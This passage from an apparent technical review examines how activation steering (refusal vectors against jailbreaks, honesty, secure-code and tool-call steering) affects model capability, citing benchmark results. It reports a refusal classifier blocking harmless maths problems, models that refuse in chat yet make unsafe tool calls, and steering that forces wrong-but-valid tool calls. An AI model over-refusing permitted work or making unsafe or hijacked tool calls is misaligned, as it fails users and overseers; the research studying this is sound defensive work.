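| Plain refusal vector | 37 / 65 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Surgical | 48 / 80 | 48 / 66 | 41 / 68 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 43 / 81 | 56 / 78 | 38 / 68 |
| CAST | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 46 / 84 | 65 / 95 | 43 / 79 |

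With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so differences of two or three points mean little. On Llama, Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote had no measurable effect on maths, although Surgical raised the share of jailbreaks that the model resisted from 48% to 83%, and Jailbreak Antidote raised it to 77%. On Qwen, the same two methods lowered GSM8K scores by 30 and 18 points respectively, which a safety team that tested only Llama would have missed.

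CAST's zeros in the table come from refusals. Sheng and colleagues examined the classifier on Llama and found that it labelled most maths problems as harmful. The model then declined to answer them, so the scores don't show whether steering damaged its arithmetic.

The plain vector's results are harder to interpret because the scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers. XSTest, the set of harmless questions that look dangerous, gives some indication:

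- Qwen still tried to answer 72% of the XSTest questions, but it solved only 1% of the GSM8K problems. The vector is unlikely to have made it refuse nearly all school maths while it was answering most questions about things like killing a process. It probably attempted the problems and wrote bad solutions.
- Gemma tried to answer only 6% of the XSTest questions, so its zeros in maths could well be refusals.
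- Llama answered even fewer, 4%, yet it solved 65% of the GSM8K problems. Its refusals depended heavily on the topic.

The plain vector stopped at least 99% of jailbreaks on all three models, so these results are for strong steering. A weaker vector might have lowered scores much less. AlphaSteer stopped 92% to 98% of the jailbreaks and stayed within 3 points of the unsteered scores on every maths test, so strong protection doesn't have to reduce maths scores much, at least on models of this size.

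### Honesty and compassion steering

Steering toward behaviours other than refusal can also lower general scores. Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty at layer 26 or compassion at layer 29. The uniform method adds the same vector to every token. The other two first measure how far each token's activation extends along the vector, and change the activation only if that value is below a threshold. The target method then moves the activation to a fixed value on the desired side of the threshold. The mirror method moves it across the threshold by an amount proportional to how far below the threshold it was.

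For each method, they chose the setting that gave the strongest trait while keeping the text coherent. The table shows the trait scores under a malicious system prompt, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

| Method | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
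| Uniform | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The target method lost 16 points with honesty steering, more than the uniform method, although its threshold was meant to spare tokens that needed no correction. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to where the threshold sat. On Llama, activations for neutral text such as MMLU questions fell around or below the threshold, so the method steered tokens that had nothing to do with lying. On Qwen3.6 27B, the target method preserved general ability with honesty steering as well.

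The size of the correction probably made this worse. The chosen target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest responses. That standard deviation comes from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do, but the shift is still very large. It would move a neutral token just below the threshold all the way to the target, whereas the mirror method would barely move that token. This fits the validity-decay account, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

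Part of the mirror method's advantage may come from steering less. The model was considerably less honest with it than with the other two methods, so its smaller loss on MMLU isn't directly comparable with theirs. The compassion results are more convincing, because the mirror method came within 7 points of the best trait score and lost almost nothing on MMLU.

Grading only the prose would have missed most of the damage. With honesty steering, the target method's responses scored 87 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the unsteered model under an honest system prompt. The coherence judge rated fluency, grammar and organisation, which can remain intact even when a model loses knowledge.

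Uniform steering also damaged the prose once it was strong enough. At compassion strengths of 4 and above, the average response grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024. A program that grew this much would probably hit the token limit. At high strengths, MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options.

### Why activation capping costs so little

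The best results for persona steering come from activation capping, which, like the target and mirror methods, acts only when an activation falls below a threshold. Lu and colleagues capped eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen layers of Llama 3.3 70B at every token. This cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on their four general benchmarks, which include GSM8K. Some settings raised scores slightly.

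Capping differs from the target method in where the activation ends up. Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the average value for the model's ordinary assistant answers, and capping raises an activation only to that threshold. Many harmless answers probably fall a little below the average, so capping must change some of them too, but the changes are small and lead to values that are common in normal use. On the validity-decay account, the activation stays in a region that the later layers handle well.

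The result is probably somewhat optimistic. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, then used the same four benchmarks to choose the best one and to report its effect on ability. When many settings have similar true effects, the best measured score tends to be partly due to luck. Testing the chosen setting on new problems would give a fairer estimate. The result also may not apply to models that write thousands of tokens before they answer, because the models tested had no reasoning training or, in Qwen's case, ran with reasoning switched off.

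### Side effects on 67 behaviours

General benchmarks can detect a loss of ability, but they don't show what else a vector changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these other changes for 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy, refusal strictness and security hardening. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B at one middle layer, adding the vector at every prompt and generated token.

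For each behaviour that they could steer reliably, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, with four samples at each. They avoided strengths that made the text degenerate, for instance by raising its perplexity under the unsteered model by more than 20%. A judge model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. If steering one behaviour reliably changed the score for another, they counted the pair as coupled.

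Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs were coupled, depending on the model. A typical coupling changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, and the largest exceeded one point. In a small check, random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the vectors' content and not just from disturbing the activations.

The angle between two vectors was a poor guide to whether they would interfere, although researchers often use it to check. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in coupling, even with the best version of the measure for each model. A symmetric measure can't work well here because the side effects often aren't symmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity to the refusal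 vector also failed to predict whether steering would change refusals.

The second premise of the low-slack hypothesis is that the intervention acts on low-slack tokens. These results make it risky to assume that a refusal vector leaves `>` and `>=` unchanged just because refusal has nothing to do with comparison operators. The angle between two vectors isn't evidence of whether steering is harmful or safe.

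Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that resembles the first-order formula. Using only unsteered text, they learned a single linear map from the steered layer to a later one, then applied it to each steering vector. For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A linear approximation is therefore useful on average, but too crude to predict what happens to one operator in one program.

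Most of the side effects followed one pattern, with about 64% of the variation in the matrix lying along a single dimension from terse to elaborate answers. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward security hardening raised the judge's score for initiative by 0.92 points. For a coding request, more initiative could mean adding an input check that nobody asked for, which might break a test that expects the original behaviour.

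One of the six groups of prompts consisted of coding tasks, such as fixing a function that should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Language models judged all the outputs, and nobody ran the code, although unit tests could have checked it. The matrix therefore shows that steering changes how a model writes about code, but not whether the code still works.

### Diffuse damage or fragile tokens

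In tests by Sheng and colleagues, steering hurt open-ended answers more than maths. They measured open-ended answers with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each steered answer with the unsteered model's answer to the same request, so 50% means no change. With Surgical steering on Qwen, the win rate fell by 44%, from 50% to 27.8%, while the GSM8K score fell by 31% and the MATH score by 28%. The order was the same for Jailbreak Antidote on Qwen and for both methods on Gemma. These results suggest that low-slack tokens don't account for most of the damage. If they did, steering should hurt maths more than ordinary prose, which has more acceptable alternatives.

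This is weak evidence for the diffuse account. The scales aren't equivalent, because a slightly worse answer can lose a comparison, while a slightly clumsier maths solution can still reach the right number. Some of the lost comparisons may also have been refusals. The maths tests also score only the final answer, so a solution contains fewer fragile tokens than a program of the same length.

The cause of the 16-point loss on MMLU is just as unclear. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter with no acceptable substitute, so it has the least possible slack. Steering may have directly changed the logits of the four letters, or it may have disrupted how the model processed the question. Steering only the question, and then only the position where the model chooses the letter, would help separate these explanations. Herbster and colleagues steered both together in their benchmark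 tests.

The near-zero losses are also not strong evidence against the low-slack hypothesis. Capping and gentle mirror steering clearly left most of the models' knowledge and arithmetic intact, but a vector could flip one narrow-margin operator in every twentieth program without changing the scores on any of these benchmarks.

None of these studies breaks its losses down by token. Herbster and colleagues come closest, measuring how improbable each steered response was under the unsteered model. They calculate a value for every token but report an average over the first 50. That average would worsen by 0.1 whether one operator's log-probability fell by 5 or all 50 tokens' log-probabilities fell by 0.1 each.

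## Steering activations to make code secure

Steering a model to write secure code is a more direct test of whether interventions break code than general benchmarks are. The steering is meant to change the code the model writes, and unit tests can check whether that code still works.

### Building a vector from safe and vulnerable code

A steering vector for secure code can be built in the same way as a refusal vector, by comparing programs instead of prompts. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of many Python tasks. They checked every answer with CodeQL, a static analyser that looks for known flaws without running the code. When a prompt produced both a safe program and a vulnerable one, they paired the two. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each program, then subtracted the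 vulnerable program's average from the safe program's. Both programs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the difference can't come from the prompt's wording.

In the simplest pairs, the two programs differ by one argument. For example, `requests.get(url, verify=False)` fetches a web page without checking the server's identity, and deleting `verify=False` fixes it. But such small edits made up less than 10% of the pairs in every vulnerability class. In the rest, the safe program had a different structure or was a complete rewrite, so the vector probably also reflects differences unrelated to security.

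Yan and Yao steered individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions. They chose the heads by switching off one at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for the safe program fell. The heads with the largest effect weren't the ones whose activations best distinguished safe code from vulnerable code, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. A probe's accuracy at detecting vulnerable code is therefore a poor guide to which heads to steer.

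### Why a security score isn't enough

One experiment in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* put a comment about security at the top of each task. StarCoder2 7B's security rate, the share of its distinct, compilable programs in which static analysers found no flaw, rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, but its pass@1 fell from 73.0% to 19.6%. Models given this comment often wrote only more comments, which contain no code for an analyser to flag.

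Static analysers also miss flaws. In *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that code with a clean report can still contain a flaw that a real attack would exploit.

A useful score has to count correctness and security in the same program. Suppose a model makes $n$ attempts at a task, $c$ of them pass the unit tests, and $b$ of those also pass the security check. Then

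$$\text{secure-pass@1} = \frac{b}{n}, \qquad \text{secure@1}_{\text{pass}} = \frac{b}{c}.$$

If 80 of 100 attempts work and 50 of those are secure, secure-pass@1 is 50% and the secure share of working programs is 62.5%. Secure-pass@1 matters more to a developer because it measures how often an attempt produces a program that is fit to use. The secure share can rise just because the model writes fewer working programs, so it means little without pass@1.

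Yan and Yao use a different joint score, $C(1-V)$, where $C$ is the share of programs that are correct and $V$ is the share that are vulnerable. The score equals the share of programs that are both correct and safe only if the two properties are independent. If half the programs are correct and half are vulnerable, the score is 25%, but the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Even an exact joint score depends on what the tests require. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 255 Python tasks with executable tests for both function and security. In one task, the model must write a function that returns deserialized data, and the starting code imports `pickle`, a Python format that can run an attacker's code when a program loads it. The reference solution reads JSON instead, and one test requires the function to reject a valid pickle. Replacing `pickle.loads`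 with `json.loads` helps a model pass these tests, but it would break an application that stores its data as pickles.

### DuoSteer adds a correctness vector

Yan and Yao found that a safety vector often made code less correct, so they built a second vector to compensate. They collected about 400 pairs per vulnerability class in which both programs were safe but only one was correct, and took the difference of means again. They also chose a separate set of heads for it, using the same switching-off test. DuoSteer adds both vectors at every generated token:

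$$a' = a + \alpha_s \frac{v_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma} + \alpha_c \frac{v_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the output of one attention head and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each of its entries. The safety term applies only at the safety heads and the correctness term only at the correctness heads. Some heads belong to both sets and receive both terms.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 70 questions about path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder, and on 51 questions for each of the other four classes. In cross-site scripting, a web page runs an attacker's script. In code injection, the program runs user input as code. The remaining classes are skipped certificate checks and unsafe deserialization, the `pickle` problem. CodeQL looked for flaws, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each program was correct. Each cell gives the result with no steering,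 with the safety vector alone and with DuoSteer:

| Vulnerability class | Vulnerable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% / 27.1% / 30.0% | 72.9% / 54.3% / 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% / 17.6% / 3.9% | 90.2% / 78.4% / 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% / 33.3% / 37.2% | 25.5% / 9.8% / 27.5% |
| Certificate checks | 5.9% / 7.8% / 7.8% | 41.2% / 60.8% / 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% / 19.6% / 0.0% | 58.8% / 54.9% / 94.1% |

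Over all 274 questions, the safety vector alone cut the number of vulnerable programs from 113 to 59, but correct programs also fell from 161 to 142. DuoSteer reduced vulnerable programs to 46 and raised correct ones to 178.

The deserialization result doesn't depend on the flawed joint score. With DuoSteer, no program was vulnerable, so the 94.1% that were correct were also safe. Without steering, only 35.3% were safe, so the share that were both correct and safe rose by at least 58.8 points. This class of flaw may be unusually easy, because about 70% of its training pairs fixed the flaw by replacing one function with another. On path traversal, where most pairs had no single kind of fix, DuoSteer made no significant difference to the joint score.

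Some of the correctness regained on code injection may come from the lower strength of the safety vector rather than from the correctness vector. Yan and Yao set the safety strength to 5 in the run without the correctness vector, but to only 2 in the DuoSteer run, where they applied the safety vector to twice as many heads. In the other four classes, the safety strength was the same in both runs.

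Safety steering may still lower the score even when the result is above the unsteered model's. The correctness vector might improve the unsteered model by just as much, and Yan and Yao don't report results for that vector alone.

### How reliable the losses are

Yan and Yao chose the steering strengths and the number of heads using the same questions they report results on, which favours every steering method in the table. When they chose DuoSteer's settings on separate data instead, the joint score fell from 79.1% to 75.9% on cross-site scripting and from 56.0% to 49.8% on certificate checks, and stayed at 94.1% on deserialization. Tuning on the test questions therefore explains only a small part of the large gains.

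The choice of judge matters more. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched one researcher's on 467 of 500 programs, but they differed considerably from the results of the unit tests, which exist for three of the classes. The unsteered model passed the tests on 43.1% of code injection tasks, while GPT-4.1 accepted its code on only 25.5%. GPT-4.1 counts an unhandled edge case as a failure, and the tests have only a few cases per task, so either could be wrong.

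In the unit tests, DuoSteer raised the pass rate from 62.7% to 88.2% on deserialization and from 43.1% to 51.0% on code injection, but lowered it from 86.3% to 78.4% on cross-site scripting. Yan and Yao didn't run the tests on programs written with the safety vector alone, so a language model's verdicts are the only evidence for the two largest losses in the table, 18.6 points on path traversal and 15.7 on code injection.

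The effects also vary between models. On Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the safety vector lowered correctness by only 1.5 points on path traversal and raised it by 7.8 points on code injection. The best steering strength was 1 in both cases, compared with 5 on Llama.

All of these results use greedy decoding. When Yan and Yao sampled at a temperature of 0.7, DuoSteer's joint score on deserialization fell from 94.1% to 39.6%. Sampling also hurt the unsteered model, whose correctness on these questions fell from 58.8% to 23.5%, so DuoSteer still did much better.

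Prompting and fine-tuning for security can also reduce correctness. When Yan and Yao listed the likely vulnerabilities in the prompt and asked the model to avoid them, correctness on deserialization fell by 43.1 points, to 15.7%. Fine-tuning on safe, correct programs lowered correctness on code injection from 25.5% to 2.0%. At least part of the loss seems to come from asking a small model for secure code, whatever the method.

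### One vector for all kinds of flaws

*Security-by-Design* describes a simpler method that uses the same vector for every task. To build the vector, the researchers showed the model a secure and an insecure version of a program, labelled A and B, and compared its activations at the two answer letters. Fifty pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set of more than 400. The researchers added the vector at one middle layer, to every token of the prompt and the answer.

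They tested it on Fu and colleagues' secure-coding tasks and averaged ten runs:

| Model | pass@1: without / with steering | secure-pass@1: without / with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% / 53.1% | 33.0% / 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% / 78.8% | 49.7% / 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% / 76.5% | 44.2% / 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 80.3% / 84.4% | 52.8% / 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% / 65.7% | 42.1% / 48.2% |
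| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% / 72.9% | 45.5% / 46.4% |

The researchers conclude that models specialised for code typically trade correctness for security. That is true of CodeLlama, but StarCoder2's pass@1 barely changed and DeepSeek-Coder's rose more than any other model's. On CWEval, a benchmark with tasks in five programming languages, steering raised Llama 3.1's pass@1 by 3.9 points and lowered that of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and Mistral by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Secure-pass@1 rose for all four. Gentle steering therefore slightly raises or lowers correctness, and whether a model specialises in code doesn't reliably predict which.

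The angle between a model's security vector and its functional-correctness vector doesn't predict the change in pass@1 either. Llama 3.1's pass@1 rose although its two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02, while CodeLlama's fell even though its vectors were somewhat better aligned, at 0.19.

The most informative test of the low-slack hypothesis used random vectors. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 with five random vectors of the same length as the security vector, and pass@1 was 75.6%, compared with 75.9% without steering. Evidently, disturbing the activations by this amount isn't enough on its own to break code. Either the right token leads its rivals by a wide margin at most of the positions that matter, or the random vectors hardly changed that margin.

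Stronger steering lowered correctness. As the strength rose from 1 to 3, Llama 3.1's pass@1 fell from 78.8% to 74.3%, slightly below its unsteered score in that experiment, while its security rate kept rising. Early in the project, steering could also make a model repeat tokens, and the researchers often had to raise the temperature to stop the repetition.

### Cryptographic code

*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) uses much more closely matched pairs of programs. Its 48,000 pairs cover four programming languages and ten kinds of cryptographic mistake. The two programs in each pair do the same task and differ only in one security decision, such as using the hash function SHA-256 instead of the weaker SHA-1.

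Some repairs changed the activations much more than others, with the largest average change 14 to 23 times the smallest. CrypSteer scales every change to the same length so that the largest don't dominate, then extracts one direction that most of the repairs share. It adds this direction to the activations at the last prompt token and at every generated token.

The CrypSteer experiments covered five models of 7 to 16 billion parameters, with 6,000 outputs per model and setting. CrypSteer raised the share of outputs with a secure choice by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points. The share that was both secure and valid rose less, by 2.3 to 9.7 points. The share of valid outputs, secure or not, fell by 1.7 to 3.2 points in four models and rose by 1.4 points in CodeGemma. Only the drop in Llama 3.1 8B was statistically significant.

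A program counts as valid if it parses or compiles, imports real libraries and connects the right cryptographic functions with suitable arguments. The programs had no common inputs and outputs, so Lu and colleagues couldn't run a standard set of tests on them.

Reversing the direction shows that the size of a push is a poor predictor of its effect on validity. In Llama, steering toward secure code lowered validity from 72.7% to 69.5%, while a push of the same length toward insecure code lowered it to 53.8%. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the reversed push slightly raised validity.

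### When the code was already secure

The net benefit of security steering depends on how many insecure choices there are to correct. In CrypSteer's results for message authentication codes, which show whether someone has altered a message, for example, Llama made the secure choice in 66.7% of unsteered outputs. Steering raised this to 93.7%. Validity fell by 9.5 points, but the share of outputs that were both secure and valid rose by 14 points.

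Qwen2.5 7B already made the secure choice 93.5% of the time. Steering lowered the validity of its code by 11.8 points without making the code more secure, so the share that was both valid and secure fell from 81.0% to 70.0%. A developer who leaves a security vector on for every request would often face the same loss of validity with no gain in security, because most functions, like `stale`, involve no security decision.

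All three steering studies tested tasks chosen for their security risks, so they don't measure how much steering harms ordinary programming. They also built their vectors from code or from instructions about code, so a refusal vector could affect a program quite differently. *Security-by-Design* includes a two-dimensional plot in which the code-security vectors are far from vectors for behaviours such as refusal. Given Ong and colleagues' results, that distance isn't evidence that a refusal vector would leave code unharmed.

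### Broken fixes or damaged tokens

Security steering could lower correctness by moving the model away from a vulnerable method that worked without giving it a safe one that works as well, just as banning `kill` would if `terminate` fails the test. It could also change choices unrelated to security, such as the operator in `stale`.

The counts behind Yan and Yao's percentages suggest that both happen. On code injection, the safety vector left nine fewer vulnerable programs and eight fewer correct ones, which is consistent with fixes that break the program. For example, `eval` runs a string as Python code, so it is an easy way to write a calculator. A model that avoids it has to parse the expression some other way, and a small model may get that wrong. All 13 of the originally correct programs could have been vulnerable, in which case steering lost no program that was both correct and secure.

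On path traversal, steering produced only four fewer vulnerable programs but 13 fewer correct ones. Unless it also made many safe programs vulnerable, giving up unsafe methods can't explain most of the drop in correct programs, which looks more like a side effect of steering.

None of the studies traced the lost correctness to particular tokens. Yan and Yao had a judge label each fault, for example as a logic error, an undefined variable or unfinished code, but they report only whether each program was correct. Counting those labels before and after steering would at least separate unfinished programs from wrong ones.

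In *Security-by-Design*, an average of at most 2.5% of Llama 3.1's steered programs failed to compile in any of ten vulnerability classes. Far more failed their unit tests. Gentle steering therefore left syntax almost entirely intact, and most failures were programs that compiled but behaved incorrectly. Without the same count for the unsteered model, it isn't clear how many of those failures steering caused.

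Slack also depends on whether the check includes security. SHA-1 and SHA-256 both produce a working hash, so a model can often write either name and pass tests that only check whether the code works. If the check also covers security, only SHA-256 passes, and the slack falls to 1. The vector is meant to change that token, so a large effect at a low-slack token can be an improvement.

CrypSteer also steers later tokens, where the activations still reflect the security decision. When Lu and colleagues compared two programs that differed only in this one choice, the activations differed along the security direction both at the name of the hash function and at later lines that were identical in the two programs.

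Strong steering damages more than a few tokens. Yan and Yao tried replacing their two vectors with a single one, built from programs that were safe and correct and programs that were neither. In all five vulnerability classes, strengths above 3 made the model produce empty answers, repeated tokens or text that wasn't code.

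## Steering in tool calls, JSON and machine-checked proofs

Gentle security steering mostly left syntax intact, but other kinds of steering can break the output format. The clearest example is tool calls, which a model writes to make other software run code, search the web or send an email.

### A vector that broke JSON

Models often call tools they don't need. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these calls in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. They told each model to begin every step of its answer with a heading, such as `### Reasoning`, `### Code` or `### Final Response`. They built a vector by the usual difference of means, subtracting the average activation at the `###` before code steps from the average at the `###` before reasoning steps.

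They added this vector at one layer, with a strength of 1, and only at the `###`, where the model is about to choose its next heading. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average number of tool calls fell from 1.93 to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%.

As a control, they had the same model write its steps in JSON, with an `action` field instead of a heading. They built a second vector from JSON transcripts and tried both vectors in both formats:

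| Vector built from | Output format | Tool calls per problem: without / with steering | Accuracy: without / with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | Markdown | 3.15 / 0.23 | 50.8% / 49.5% |
| Markdown | JSON | 1.05 / 0.38 | 33.0% / 32.5% |
| JSON | Markdown | 3.15 / 2.66 | 50.8% / 52.3% |
| JSON | JSON | 1.05 / 0.30 | 33.0% / 1.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to output that was often malformed. The loss of tool calls can't explain it, because the Markdown vector removed almost as many calls from the JSON answers without lowering accuracy much.

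Low slack can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. The collapse seems to fit the low-slack hypothesis, since JSON's braces, quotation marks and field names have few substitutes. But the answers in the second row were also in JSON, with just as many fragile tokens, and they did not collapse. For the output to collapse, the vector also has to push those tokens in a harmful direction, as the second premise requires.

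The difference might come from where the vector is added. The characters `###` appear only at headings, whereas braces and quotation marks appear throughout a JSON object. If the software added the JSON vector at every quotation mark, it could make the model start a new step in the middle of a field. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't report where in the JSON they added either vector, or which part of the output broke. They also don't report the vectors' lengths, so the JSON vector may have had a stronger effect because it was longer.

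They call these controls preliminary because the tests cover only one model and one subject. The result is good evidence that steering can ruin structured output, but weak evidence about which tokens are responsible. Repeating the test with a schema mask to force valid JSON would help show whether the vector damaged only the format, in which case the answers inside the JSON would be mostly right.

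### Steering every token without breaking the call

A month later, in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered at every position, including the brackets and field names inside each call. They built the vector by comparing prompts where the model was likely to call a tool with prompts where it was unlikely to.

Qwen3-4B's tool calls stayed well-formed at steering strengths from −2 to +2. Most of them should have failed if steering fragile tokens were enough to break them. With three tools available, a strength of +2 raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 7% to 82%. Malformed calls appeared only at +3, and only in the setting where the model already used its tool most. Under strong steering, Gemma 4 E4B and gpt-oss-20b began to call tools that didn't exist.

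Changing the vector's strength from −4 to +4 changed the log-probability of the token that opens a tool call by 37, a factor of about $10^{16}$ in probability. The brackets inside the calls stayed correct over much of this range, so the vector must either have changed their logits far less or shifted the logits of the correct and competing tokens by similar amounts. A vector's effect on one decision is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the syntax that follows.

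When Qwen3-4B could run real web searches, steering it to search more often raised its accuracy on obscure factual questions from 29% to 56%.

### A valid call to the wrong tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, changed which tool the model called. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over a few requests that needed that tool. To switch from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's and added the difference to the activations once, just before the model wrote its answer.

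One experiment covered all 210 ordered pairs from a list of 15 tools. Across eight models, steering switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time.

When the switch succeeded, the argument names usually fitted the new tool. They were valid in 104 of 120 calls (87%) by Gemma 3 4B, 121 of 148 (82%) by Qwen 3 4B and 121 of 126 (96%) by Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues checked only the names here, not whether the values made sense. They also stopped each call after 24 tokens, so longer calls might not have ended correctly.

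The values could be absurd. For example, given the request "Set alarm for 7am", Gemma generated a call for a route from "current location" to "nearest hospital" when steered toward the directions tool, and a call for the price of Apple shares when steered toward the stock-price tool.

Software rejects a malformed tool call before it does anything, but a schema validator would accept a call that is valid but wrong, and the software would then run it. Suppose an agent can call `restart_process` or `kill_process`, and both take a process number. If the agent calls `kill_process` instead of `restart_process`, the call is still valid, but it shuts down a program that the user wanted to keep running.

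Steering probably had little direct effect on the arguments. In a smaller test, Wu and colleagues wrote the new tool's name into the answer and let the model continue without steering. On the 23 pairs where steering had switched Llama's choice, each method produced 13 calls that matched the schema. These results came from steering at the last layer, which changes only the scores for the first output token. The model then generates arguments to fit the new name.

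Wu and colleagues deliberately aimed the steering vector at a wrong tool. The damage falls on a single low-slack token, which is enough to make the call wrong even if the rest is flawless. Their result confirms that steering can change such a token, but not that a safety vector would.

Some failures were easier to catch because the steered call named a tool that wasn't on the list. This happened in 14 of 180 steered calls on lists of real airline and retail tools. In one, a request to list airports produced `get_all_airports`, which joins the first word of the new tool's name to words from the old one. A schema mask could have prevented calls to unlisted tools, but not a switch between two listed tools.

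### Refusal vectors in tool calls

A safety team is more likely to use a refusal vector. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested one on five models with tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. When a model refused a harmful request in ordinary chat, it still made an unsafe tool call on a matching request 10% to 52% of the time, depending on the model.

Steering toward refusal almost eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless calls or degraded the output. A more limited change, which restored the refusal signal to its level in chat, prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model made no call at all. Much of the damage to harmless requests therefore seems to come from missing calls, not broken JSON. The experiment's automatic checks cover 20 forbidden actions, such as filling an approval field with "skip_approval",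 but not whether a harmless call has the right arguments.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) built the steering vectors in *PRISM* from harmful tool calls instead of refusals in chat. Steering reduced Llama 3.1 8B's harmful calls in Arabic by 22 percentage points, although they used no Arabic to build the vector. They chose the steering strength aiming to preserve legitimate tool use, and scored harmless calls separately with the official checker of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark.

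Separate scoring is needed to distinguish a safer model from one that has become worse at calling tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that BFCL scores the form of a call, but not whether the model should have asked for confirmation first or whether the call repeats an earlier one, so a model can score well and still make these errors.

### How Lean checks a proof

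Formal proofs have a much stricter checker than tool calls. In this short Lean proof, two natural numbers add up to zero, so both must be zero:

```lean
theorem both_zero (a b : Nat) (h : a + b = 0) : a = 0 ∧ b = 0 := by
  constructor
  · omega
  · omega
```

The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that transform the current goal. `constructor` splits the goal into `a = 0` and `b = 0`, and the arithmetic tactic `omega` proves each one. As *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains, Lean treats the theorem as a type and its proof as a term of that type. Lean therefore checks the proof by checking that the term has the right type.

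*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes how Lean checks a proof. Lean parses each tactic, matches it against the current goal and any lemmas it uses, and records either the new goals or an error. At the end, a component called the kernel checks the whole proof.

Each tactic can be valid even if the proof fails. Without the last line, the first two tactics would still work, but Lean would reject the proof because `b = 0` would remain unproved. If a tactic cites a lemma that doesn't exist, Lean reports an error at that tactic. When Kim and Yun train provers, they count every later tactic as failed too, because the model wrote it after an invalid one.

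### Steering a theorem prover

Steering doesn't necessarily stop a model from writing valid proofs. In *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, Kirtania and Iyer (2025) built a vector from the difference in activations between paired prompts, using about 7,400 pairs. Both prompts in a pair described the same proof step, but one also included reasoning in ordinary language. Adding the vector to a prover's activations made it write explanatory comments between tactics.

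They tested three provers with 7 billion parameters on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, and two of them on the 657 Lean problems in PutnamBench, which come from a harder university competition:

| Prover | miniF2F: without / with steering | PutnamBench: without / with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 26.6% / 28.1% | not tested |
| InternLM2 7B | 28.7% / 32.4% | 4 / 4 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% / 66.4% | 6 / 7 |

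The 18-point gain is doubtful. When Kirtania and Iyer sort that prover's miniF2F proofs by length, the counts add up to 128 without steering, 128 with steering and 162 for the "total". The reported 66.4% is 162 out of 244, so it may include every theorem that the model proved in either run. In that case, the steered run proved no more theorems than the unsteered run, although 34 of its 128 were theorems that the unsteered run missed. In a separate test of which layers to steer, the same prover reached only 49.5% to 51.6%.

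The steered model still proved about half the theorems, which is evidence, even on the pessimistic reading, that changing the activations doesn't always ruin formal output. But steering seemed to help less with long proofs, and the number of proofs with more than 15 steps fell from 26 to 21. Kirtania and Iyer suggest that the added reasoning introduces noisy intermediate steps. Small errors at fragile tokens could produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

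These provers are also far weaker than current ones. They solved about 1% of PutnamBench, whereas *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88%.

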